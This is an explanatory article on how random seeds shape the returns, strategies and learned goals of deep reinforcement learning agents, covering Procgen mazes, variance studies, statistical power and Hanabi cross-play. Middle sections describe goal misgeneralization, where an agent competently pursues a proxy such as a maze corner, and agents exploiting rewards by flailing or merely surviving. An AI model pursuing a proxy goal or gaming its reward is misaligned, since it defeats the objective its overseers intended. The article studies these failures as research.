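# How random seeds change the policies and goals learned by deep reinforcement learning

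## What does a random seed change when an agent is trained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and sometimes receives a reward, a number that scores what it has just done. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns the observations into actions. Training the network uses millions of random numbers, and the computer usually generates all of them from one starting number, the random seed.

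Training the same network twice with the same code, reward and environment but different seeds produces two different agents. Their scores usually differ. They may also reach the same score in different ways, or even pursue different goals, which can go unnoticed until the environment changes. Evidence about one of these differences is often mistaken for evidence about another.

### How an agent learns from reward

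In a simple example, the agent is a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. It can step up, down, left or right, and it earns a reward when it reaches the cheese. One attempt at one maze is an episode, and the total reward in an episode is the return. Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly, so cheese found sooner counts for a little more. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the mouse sees to what it does. A neural network gives each possible step a probability, and a random draw using those probabilities picks the step.

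Most experiments with agents of this kind use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each update, the mouse plays for a while under its current policy, and the program records every observation, action and reward. The program then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy would bring on average from the same position. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. It makes these adjustments over several passes through the record, using small random portions called minibatches. Then it discards the record, and the mouse plays again under the new policy.

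PPO also limits how far one round can move the policy. If the mouse went left with probability 0.25 and that turned out well, the algorithm at its usual setting stops rewarding increases in that probability beyond 0.30. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 with no limit of any kind.

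The mouse comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In the easier of its two settings, each round of training runs 64 copies of a game for 256 steps each, or 16,384 steps in total, and a full run of 25 million steps takes about 1,500 rounds. The policy trained in each round collects the experience for the next. Unlike a network that learns to label photographs, the mouse doesn't have its whole dataset before training starts. If two mice turn different ways early on, they learn from different experience, so they turn different ways more often later.

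### Where the random numbers go

The first random numbers of a run set the network's initial weights. At the start of each episode, another random number picks the next level, which here is a maze. The mouse's action at each step is drawn at random from the policy's probabilities. After each round, more random numbers sort the recorded steps into minibatches.

Researchers could give each of these uses its own seed, but they commonly use one seed for all or nearly all of them. In *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), eight copies of the environment run in parallel, and each is seeded with the run's seed plus its own position from 0 to 7. A run with seed 0 uses environment seeds 0 to 7, and a run with seed 8 uses 8 to 15. *WATERFALL* (2026) uses one set of training seeds for both the noise of the optimization and the randomness of the environment. Two runs with different seeds then start from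 different weights and also see different data, so when they end differently, nobody can tell which of the two was responsible. Most of what researchers know about "the effect of the seed" is about the combined effect of both.

A few studies have separated the sources of randomness that a seed controls. For *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone built a version of deep Q-learning, an older algorithm than PPO, in which each source of randomness could be turned on or off separately. They trained it on the Atari game Breakout. With every source off, five runs had identical scores throughout training. They then turned on one source at a time, did five runs for each, and measured the standard deviation of the final scores as a percentage of the average. It was 43.61% when only the initial weights varied, 16.85% for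 exploratory actions, and 6.69% for minibatches. Randomness in the game itself gave 37.65%, but this overstates its importance because the random version of the game was much harder, so the standard deviation was divided by an average of only 29 points, compared with 109 to 133 in the other groups.

Five runs are too few to rank these sources of randomness, so Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish that initial weights matter more than exploratory actions. They attribute the differences between runs to a "cascading effect": a small difference in early experience changes the policy, the changed policy collects different experience, and the gap between the runs widens. In their curves, the spread starts small and grows during training.

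In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) tested whether some starting networks lead to better scores than others. They trained agents to control simulated bodies from images. For each task, they took ten combinations of initial weights and first experience, and from each combination they started two runs that shared nothing else. If some starting networks did lead to better scores, the two runs in each pair should have scored alike, but the correlation between their scores was around zero.

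The two studies' apparently conflicting results on initial weights may simply reflect their different algorithms and tasks, but a cascade would also produce both. In a cascade, changing only the initial weights is enough to make two runs diverge, and so is keeping those weights and changing the other sources of randomness. On that reading, the initial weights are one disturbance among several and do not determine a run's outcome on their own. However, both studies measured scores, so neither could show whether the starting weights have a more lasting influence on an agent's strategy or goal.

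The cascade also explains why a fixed seed does not guarantee a repeatable run. Networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many sums in parallel and by default do not always round them in the same way. When Nagarajan and colleagues fixed every seed and left only this source of variation on, the final scores still spread by 12.41%. The five agents had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding errors grew large enough to change an action. Deterministic GPU arithmetic removes the problem on one machine, but the same deterministic program gave a different learning curve on a second machine with different hardware and software. Large systems can also vary because their computations are distributed or their environments run out of step with one another. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains language models to act in simulated shops and households,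 fixes its seed at 0 but does not claim that these parts of a run will repeat exactly.

### Levels the agent has never seen

An agent that always plays the same levels can score well by memorizing them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. But tests on levels of the same difficulty in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

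Procedural generation is the remedy. An algorithm builds each level from a number, and it can build practically as many as anyone wants. In the maze game the level number settles the size of the maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, along with the layout of the walls and the place of the cheese. The same number always gives the same maze. Papers call this number a seed as well, which invites confusion, because it has nothing to do with the seed of the training run. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the usual practice: their agents train on levels 1 to 200 of each game and face the full range of levels in the test. Every run thus has the same 200 mazes to learn from, whatever its seed. The seed decides when each maze comes up and what the mouse does in it. (The harder setting allows 500 training levels and 200 million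 steps.)

The training set is deliberately limited to 200 levels so that the test can measure how well agents generalize to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues found that in almost all the games, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

The new levels in this test are built by the same algorithm and rules as the training levels, so if cheese can lie anywhere in the training mazes, it can lie anywhere in the test mazes. An out-of-distribution test presents situations that the training rules could not have produced. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made such tests by altering Procgen games. In one of them, the cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze and somewhere else in the test. An agent that scores well on unseen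 mazes of the ordinary kind may still do poorly on mazes like these.

### Return, strategy and goal

Suppose two mice were trained with different random seeds in mazes where the cheese is always in the upper right corner. In each of the following invented cases, the mice differ in only one respect.

In the first case, the two mice differ in return: one reaches the cheese in nine mazes out of ten and the other in six. The second mouse's lower return is no sign that it has a goal other than cheese. It may just be worse at reaching the cheese, perhaps because it gets stuck in dead ends.

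Now suppose both mice reach the cheese every time. One reads the route from the picture of the maze and takes it directly. The other follows the right-hand wall, in and out of every dead end, and arrives later. They have the same goal and earn the same total reward, though with discounting the slower mouse's return would be slightly lower. They differ in strategy, which is how a policy earns its return. Total reward doesn't reveal this difference, so finding it requires watching the mice or examining their networks.

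In the last case both mice read the route and walk straight to the upper right corner. They take the same steps in every maze and do equally well on mazes they have never seen, as long as the cheese stays in the corner. When the cheese is moved, one mouse goes to it, while the other walks competently past it to the empty corner. The mice differ in their learned goal, the objective that best describes what a trained agent competently pursues. Langosco and colleagues call this the "behavioral objective" and contrast it with the intended objective, which the reward was meant to instil. The definition depends only on behaviour, so it does not require anything in the mouse's network to represent a corner.

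Comparing two agents' returns therefore doesn't show whether they have the same goal. Comparing their strategies isn't reliable either, since the wall-follower and the route-reader were both trying to reach the cheese.

### When the reward leaves the goal open

In the corner mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the upper right corner" earn exactly the same reward, so the reward cannot distinguish between them however long the agent trains. This is an example of underspecification, in which several solutions fit the training data or earn the reward equally well but behave differently elsewhere. Going to the corner is a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended objective in training but can stop coinciding with it later.

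Something other than the reward must then determine which goal the agent learns. It may be an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of the network and training algorithm to learn some goals more easily than others. The corner, for example, may be easier to learn than the look of cheese. It may also be chance differences between training runs, which depend on the seed. If the inductive bias were strong enough, every seed would produce a mouse that seeks the corner, and the goal would be wrong but predictable. Underspecification therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that different seeds will lead to different goals.

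The second mouse is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy instead of the intended objective. According to Langosco and colleagues, this requires training levels varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the new situation, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but diverges from it in the test. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is correct, as it was in the mazes, where only cheese gave a reward.

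A mouse that wanders aimlessly when the cheese moves has lost its competence, and its behaviour is little evidence of any goal. To distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is executing a fixed policy with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the first explanation fits better and the agent still earns little of the intended reward. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and of 0.0674 for an agent that had memorized a route and was lost once off it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and requires a prior list of possible goals that is hard to write down, so in practice researchers move the goal and observe what the agent does.

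That method can only distinguish between goals that predict different behavior in the test. Before the cheese moved, the mouse's behavior fitted cheese-seeking as well as corner-seeking, and a thousand more mazes of the same kind would not have helped. Moving the cheese ruled out "go to the cheese". But "go to the upper right corner" and "go to the place farthest from the lower left corner" still predict the same path in a square maze, so distinguishing them would take a maze of another shape.

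## How much do returns vary from seed to seed?

How much returns vary across seeds depends heavily on the algorithm and the task. For some combinations, the standard deviation across seeds (roughly, how far a typical run lands from the average) is a few percent of the average return. For others it is nearly half, often because some runs never learned at all. The strongest evidence comes from fixed environments, mostly simulated robotics tasks. In procedurally generated environments, researchers have typically trained only three to ten agents per algorithm. Those runs show that returns vary, but there are too few of them to tell whether a few failed runs caused the variation.

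### Ten runs of the same program

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known demonstration. The researchers trained HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, ten times with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups came from the same source, as these did.

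Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) had already reported the same split with the same figures in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, so the two papers count as one experiment. Islam and colleagues also split ten runs on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and found no significant difference (p = 0.18). The HalfCheetah figures are averages of tests made throughout the learning curves, so they don't measure the difference in final return. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split shows that seeds can produce a misleading comparison, but not how often they do.

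Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests find a significant difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 HalfCheetah runs of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for controlling robots. At the usual threshold, a test should find a difference 5% of the time. With five runs in each group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal spreads, found one slightly more often than that. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs to estimate the uncertainty, found one about 10% of the time. The paper also reports a comparison of five runs against five in which both tests found a significant difference (p = 0.031 on Welch's), even though both groups used the same DDPG code.

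A proper test on five runs doesn't often give a wrong result, but five runs can still leave the average return very uncertain. Henderson and colleagues measured an average of 3,043 for PPO on HalfCheetah, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,920 to 4,165, more than a third of the average in each direction. On Hopper, PPO averaged 2,715, with an interval of only 2,589 to 2,847. DDPG's interval on Hopper was far wider, from 607 to 2,370. The spread therefore depends on both the algorithm and the task.

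### Runs that never start learning

Bjorck and colleagues trained 40 agents on each of five tasks that involve controlling simulated bodies from images. They chose the tasks on which earlier results for the same algorithm had varied most, so their figures represent a bad case rather than a typical one. The standard deviation of the returns averaged 181.0, compared with an average return of 404.8.

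When Bjorck and colleagues trained agents to make a two-legged body walk, several runs had not improved after 500 of the 1,000 training episodes, and most of those never did. The other runs varied relatively little. A standard deviation can hide this pattern. They measured an average score of 769.1 and a standard deviation of 350.1, which is similar to the result if four runs in five scored 960 and the fifth scored 0 (an average of 768 and a standard deviation of 384).

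Besides the starting weights and first experience, which had shown no effect on scores, the researchers tested several explanations for the failed runs. To check whether the task demanded such precise movements that only a lucky agent would find them, they replaced a growing share of a trained agent's actions with random ones. The agent's return fell gradually, so the task was fairly forgiving. To check whether the failing agents had never learned to interpret the images, they started new runs with the image-processing layers of a successful one. The average standard deviation barely changed, from 181.0 to 174.2. The chance variation in the final test was also too small to matter.

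They found the cause in the last step of the network, which passes each output through a function called tanh. This function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the limits of the force that a joint can apply. A small change in a number near zero changes the action, but for large positive or negative numbers the tanh curve is almost flat, and the action stays at its limit. Training depends on calculating how a small change in the weights would change the action, and therefore the expected return. On the flat part of the curve, the result is almost zero, so the weights hardly change. All the runs seem to have started in this state, and most left it, but the failed runs did not.

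Bjorck and colleagues then rescaled the signals entering the last layer to a fixed size, penalized large outputs, and gave the network extra early training in processing images. With these three remedies combined, the average standard deviation across 40 seeds per task fell from 181.0 to 81.8, while the average return rose from 404.8 to 594.0. On the walking task, the standard deviation fell from 350.1 to 6.2. Over a wider set of 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, and by more than two thirds after further changes aimed at tasks with rare rewards. Some standard remedies, such as raising the learning rate slowly at the start or capping the size of each update, left the spread on the walking task at least as large as before.

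The remedies did not remove all the variation. On a task in which a simulated finger has to turn an object, the standard deviation only fell from 221.2 to 183.1. Four of the five tasks with the most remaining variation gave rewards rarely, and in such tasks a run's result may depend on when the agent first happens to find a reward. Results were worse with the remedies on two of the 21 tasks. The study covered one algorithm on one set of tasks, and an algorithm without a tanh at the end would need other remedies.

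### One agent, many scores

Some of the apparent variation between seeds is variation in a single agent's scores from game to game. In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination, and had every trained agent play 100 games. In Breakout, the scores covered nearly the full range possible on the first level, which a reader would not guess from the summary of 209.3 ± 3.2. In Q*bert, individual agents trained with the A2C algorithm had two clusters of scores. The average score, 2,425, lay between the clusters, where few games ended. In Space Invaders, by contrast, two clusters appeared when the scores of all ten agents were pooled.

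A little algebra separates the two kinds of variation. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between agents' true average scores, and σ_w the standard deviation between the games of one agent. If each agent plays m games, the variance of the measured averages is

σ_b² + σ_w² / m.

Playing more games shrinks only the second term, and it requires no more training. Clary and colleagues warn that with only a few games per agent, the second term can make ten equally good agents look unequal. Bjorck and colleagues tested each agent on ten episodes and found the second term small compared with the first, so the agents from their failed runs really were worse.

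### Games with generated levels

Raileanu and Fergus's Procgen results come from ten runs per game in the easier setting. PPO's average return on unseen levels of BigFish was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.3, or 35% of the average. In BossFight, its return was 7.4 ± 0.4 on unseen levels and 8.0 ± 0.4 on training levels, so the standard deviation was about 5% of the average in both cases. Agents varied no more on new levels of that game than on familiar ones, though this may not be true of other games. PPO's returns on training levels were 6.1 ± 0.8 in Plunder and 6.9 ± 1.0 in Climber. Variation relative to the average also depends on the algorithm. Raileanu and Fergus's own method, IDAAC, scored 18.5 ± 1.2 on unseen levels of BigFish, so its standard deviation was about the same as PPO's but only 6% of a much higher average.

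These figures don't include the variation that comes from the choice of training levels. Every agent trains on the same 200 levels, so we can't tell from new seeds whether an agent would learn more or less about the game from a different 200. The practice of using the same 200 levels has continued from *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

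Craftax, a newer benchmark, is a survival game with algorithmically generated worlds. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) reports three PPO runs of about two billion steps each, with final returns of 42.35, 40.74 and 42.62. Three more runs used a curriculum, a planned sequence of training situations, and ended at 45.40, 47.50 and 45.33. About halfway through training, one of these three was beating an enemy warrior in 57% of the episodes in which it entered the mines, while the other two almost never beat one. The three runs acquired this skill at very different times, but their final returns barely reflect the difference.

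The table compares the spreads. The percentages are only a rough guide, because each task has its own scale and the zero point of a return is arbitrary. The row for the hovering robot comes from *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo. Five runs with the same seed were identical in that system, so the entire 7% spread comes from the seed.

| Task | Generated levels | Runs | Average return | Standard deviation | As % of average | Source |
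|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish, unseen levels (PPO) | yes | 10 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 35 | Raileanu and Fergus |
| BossFight, unseen levels (PPO) | yes | 10 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 5 | Raileanu and Fergus |
| Climber, training levels (PPO) | yes | 10 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 14 | Raileanu and Fergus |
| Craftax (PPO) | yes | 3 | 41.91 | 1.01 | 2 | *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* |
| Hovering robot | no | 5 | 18.08 | 1.27 | 7 | *GzDRL* |
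| Walking body, original | no | 40 | 769.1 | 350.1 | 46 | Bjorck and colleagues |
| Walking body, with remedies | no | 40 | 964.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | Bjorck and colleagues |

These results don't suggest that returns vary more on generated levels than on fixed tasks. The largest figure in the table is the original 46% for the walking task, which is fixed. But Bjorck and colleagues picked that task for its variability, and nobody has run a generated game with enough seeds to see whether a similar share of runs fail.

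Some runs still fail with newer algorithms. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) uses language models to write reinforcement learning algorithms. One of the resulting programs was tested on MountainCar, a classic task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. It succeeded in eight runs out of ten, with returns between −154 and −121, and failed in the other two, with returns of −200. The standard algorithm failed in all ten runs, so its return was −200 every time.

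Agents can also perform similarly in training but differently in evaluation. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trained agents to reach assigned targets in an 8-by-8 world. Two runs had similar success rates in training, 39% and 37%, but in evaluation one reached its targets 67% of the time and the other 39%. The agents received their targets as an input, so these figures measure how well each could reach a given target.

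*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) found small differences between seeds for agents that learn only from data collected beforehand. It compared four such algorithms on four tasks and found an average variance across seeds of 0.0025 to 0.0043 in the success rate, or a standard deviation of about 5 to 7 percentage points. When the data is fixed, a small early difference can't change the data an agent learns from later, so the cascade described by Nagarajan and colleagues can't start. The result is consistent with that explanation, but the study didn't test it by training the same algorithms with and without fresh experience.

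### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new algorithm earns more than an old one. Let σ be the standard deviation across seeds, the same for both algorithms, and δ the true difference between their average returns. With n runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n), which is its own typical distance from δ. A test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the measured value exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be larger still, by 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

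n = 2 × 2.80² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

If the difference is as large as the standard deviation, each algorithm needs 16 runs. If it is half the standard deviation, each needs 63, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to language models trained with reinforcement learning, where establishing a gain of five percentage points took 16 runs per version and a gain of two points took about a hundred. It also warns against calculating the standard deviation from successive checkpoints of one run, or from the questions of one test, instead of from separate runs.

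In Procgen, detecting a 10% improvement over PPO would take about 5 runs per algorithm in BossFight and 194 in BigFish, if the new algorithm had the same spread as PPO. Raileanu and Fergus reported an improvement in BigFish from 3.7 to 18.5, which is large enough to detect with a handful of runs. By the same formula, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 1.25 standard deviations with ten runs per algorithm and 2.3 with three.

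Colas and colleagues compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test found no significant difference. They calculated that the test would miss a true difference that large 51% of the time with five runs of each, and 19% of the time with ten. (They used a one-sided test, which needs slightly fewer runs than the formula above.) When they did ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

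The calculation needs a value for σ, which a small pilot study tends to underestimate. In one example from Colas and colleagues, the calculation gave 17 runs per algorithm with the correct σ, but only 7 with an unlucky though plausible estimate from five pilot runs. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. The formula also assumes that returns roughly follow a bell curve, which was not true on the walking task, where most runs did well and a few failed completely.

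Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested confidence intervals without that assumption. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 small, classic environments and treated the resulting scores as the true ones. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and environment, and computed 95% bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's overall score. Such intervals should miss the true score at most 5% of the time. When all environments counted equally, the intervals missed more often than that in small samples, and Jordan and colleagues concluded that nobody should rely on them with fewer than 100 seeds. A different weighting, designed so that no algorithm could win through a lucky choice of environments, gave reliable intervals from smaller samples, but they were too wide to separate the algorithms. Finding the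 best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

The figure of 100 is consistent with the 16 from the power calculation, which covers one comparison on one task with a known spread. Jordan and colleagues wanted intervals that held for eight algorithms at once over many tasks. Each interval therefore has to reach far into the tails of the distribution, about which a small sample of runs contains little information. Their environments were also much simpler than Procgen, so 100 is a reason to be wary of small samples rather than a rule for every experiment.

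Few researchers have the compute to run 100 seeds in larger environments. Cobbe and colleagues used four for Procgen, where one PPO run takes about 3 GPU-hours in the easier setting and 24 in the harder one. Running 100 seeds on each of the 16 games would take about 4,800 or 38,400 GPU-hours, respectively, for a single algorithm. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose ten seeds for *CRAX*, a set of fast robot simulations, after finding that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. Ten is a sensible compromise for estimating an average, but by the formula, ten runs would still miss many differences smaller than the standard deviation.

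### Low returns and learned goals

In the walking task, part of the variance between seeds came from the implementation. Changes to the network and its training removed 98% of the standard deviation, while the body, task and reward stayed the same. The failed runs earned much less than the others, but training could not use this difference to improve them because the tanh was saturated. Underspecification is the opposite problem, in which different solutions earn similar rewards, and more reliable training does not necessarily solve it.

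The agents in the failed runs lacked competence; they had not acquired some other goal. Their joints pushed at or near full force throughout training, and they never learned to walk or, as far as anyone reported, to do anything else. The mouse that wandered aimlessly and the car that never climbed its hill also lacked competence.

Some agents with disappointing returns are harder to classify. They had found ways of earning the reward they were trained on, but poorer ones. In Hopper, an agent earns a small bonus for every moment it stays upright, and Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG agents could learn merely to survive to the end of the episode. In Swimmer, an agent could get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing without learning to swim, and its rising learning curve looked like success until the researchers watched the videos.

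## Do agents with equal training scores follow the same strategy?

Agents with equal training scores often follow different strategies. The clearest evidence comes from cooperative games, where agents can score highly with the partners they trained with but almost nothing with partners from other runs. In games with generated levels, there is a good argument that equally successful policies can act differently on new levels, but the evidence that separate runs do so is less direct. Some training methods remove most of these differences between runs.

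### Equally good in training, different on new levels

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. If the robot trains in only a few zoos, it can learn to read all of their maps correctly, so it gets more reward in training by using the map than by looking through the windows. In new zoos it may misread the map, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have worked better.

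The map contains everything the robot needs, but many ways of reading maps fit all the training zoos and give different answers in a new one. Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Call the agent's evidence from its training levels D. Many possible environments M fit this evidence, because they are identical on the training levels and differ only elsewhere. Given some prior beliefs about which environments are likely, Bayes's rule assigns each of them a probability, P(M | D). On a new level the agent is in one of these environments but cannot see which. If J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M, the return to expect on new levels is the average

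Σ P(M | D) × J_M(π),

where the sum runs over all the environments that fit. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe everything that matters. It is "epistemic" here because the agent lacks knowledge: the map is in full view, but the robot has not seen enough maps to know how to read it. Two policies can have the same return on the training levels, where all the environments agree, and very different averages over the environments.

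Ghosh and colleagues used a guessing game to show that agents with equal training scores can follow different strategies. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. Each wrong guess costs a point, and the game ends when the agent is right or has made 20 guesses. The researchers trained an agent by deep Q-learning on 10,000 pictures. It always gave the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the game ended. They compared this agent with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked down the list of labels from most to least probable. All three performed equally well in training, but the trained agent did worst on new pictures.

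Suppose the evidence makes a new picture 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat. An agent that sticks to "shirt" loses 20 points one time in five, or 4 points on average. An agent that tries "shirt" and then "coat" loses 0.2 points on average. If an agent can't remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then says "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses about 0.8 points on average. On the training pictures, the agent knows every label, so these differences disappear.

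The argument shows that different strategies can earn equal training returns, but not that different seeds lead to different strategies. Ghosh and colleagues built the two better variants themselves. Deep Q-learning trains agents to give a fixed answer to each picture, because that is optimal when the labels are known. New seeds would therefore probably produce more agents that repeat their mistakes, and might change only which mistakes those are.

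### Do separate runs disagree on new levels?

If several policies have learned the same levels and choose different actions on a new one, at least some of them are probably wrong. Ghosh and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four PPO policies at once, each on its own random sample of the 200 training levels. LEEP trains each policy to earn rewards and penalizes it for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If three policies give going left a probability of 1 and the fourth gives going right a probability of 1, the combined policy goes each way half the time. A plain average would go right only a quarter of the time. The agent therefore sticks to one action where its four policies agree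 on it and tries several where they differ.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with five seeds each. On new levels, its return was higher than PPO's in Maze, Dodgeball and Heist. In BigFish it matched PPO's return and varied less between seeds. When they cut the training set to 50 mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training until it was below the untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty also did better than PPO in new mazes, though not as well as LEEP. Four identical policies would have done no better than one, so the ensemble's members must have differed. However, LEEP trains its policies on different samples of levels, so the seed is not the only possible cause of the differences.

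A second algorithm, ExpGen, uses disagreement more directly. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained ten policies for reward with ordinary PPO, without a penalty to keep them alike. They trained one more policy to explore by rewarding it for reaching positions unlike those it had already visited in the same episode. At each step of a new level, each of the ten policies draws an action. If enough of them agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the exploring policy takes over for a few steps to try to reach a place where the ten agree again.

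In Maze, PPO's average return over ten runs was 9.1 on training levels and 5.6 on new ones, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, so the runs had almost the same returns. ExpGen scored 8.3 on new mazes. The cheese is worth 10 points, so PPO solved 56% of the new mazes and ExpGen solved 83%. If the ten policies had always drawn the same action, ExpGen would have behaved like a single PPO policy and scored about 5.6. Because it solved 27 more mazes in every hundred, the policies must have drawn different actions at some point in roughly 27% of the mazes or more.

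That figure is only a rough indication of how often strategies differ, because the policies sample their actions at random. Even identical policies would sometimes take different actions in positions where more than one action is likely. A more accurate measurement would compare the probabilities that separately trained policies give to each action in the same positions.

Zisselman and colleagues also trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it couldn't see the walls or the cheese. It could work out which maze it was in by bumping into walls, then follow the route for that maze. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy on new ones. Agents that can see the maze may also rely partly on recognizing it. With 200 training mazes, the performance gap between training and new mazes was 38.8% for agents trained to reach the cheese and 1.7% for agents trained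 to explore.

Disagreement was much less useful in some other games. ExpGen scored below PPO on new levels of Plunder (5.5 against 7.8) and Leaper (4.0 against 4.9). In tests by Zisselman and colleagues, LEEP scored 0.5 on new levels of BossFight, where PPO scored 7.4. LEEP scored 0.3 on the training levels, so it had failed to learn the game.

### Levers and partners from other runs

Games for two cooperating players are a good way to compare strategies, because a mismatch lowers the score. Counting how often two agents choose different actions is cruder, because different actions may be equally good. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate training run. If two agents each do well in self-play but do badly together in cross-play, they have learned incompatible strategies.

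*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn its payoff, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they earn nothing.

Agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1 point every time. Nothing in the game distinguishes these nine levers, so chance determines which one a pair settles on. Agents from two different runs will have settled on the same lever one time in nine, so their expected score when paired in cross-play is 1/9 (about 0.11). Hu and colleagues trained agents with 30 seeds. Every run earned 1 point in self-play, but agents from different runs failed to coordinate. A researcher who measured only the spread of self-play returns would conclude that the seed had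 no effect.

The figure of one in nine holds only if training is equally likely to end at any of the nine levers. If a run settles on lever i with probability p_i, two runs match with probability Σ p_i². For example, if some quirk of the network led 60% of runs to one lever and 5% to each of the other eight, two runs would match with probability 0.6² + 8 × 0.05² = 0.38. The cross-play score therefore depends on both the number of equivalent solutions and how strongly training favours one of them.

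### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game with the same problem on a much larger scale. Players try to lay down cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can see each other's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Good players use hints to convey more than their literal content. For example, a pair might agree to point out a colour only when the card can be played immediately.

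Agents trained by self-play invent conventions that differ between runs. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while a partner from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

The table gives average scores for two players. SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) is a self-play method, and the "extra task" trains the network to predict which of its own cards it can play or discard.

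| Training method | Runs | Self-play | Cross-play | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 12 | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues, 2020 |
| SAD with extra task | 12 | 24.09 | 17.65 | Hu and colleagues, 2020 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 12 | 23.93 | 15.32 | Hu and colleagues, 2020 |
| SAD with both | 12 | 24.06 | 22.07 | Hu and colleagues, 2020 |

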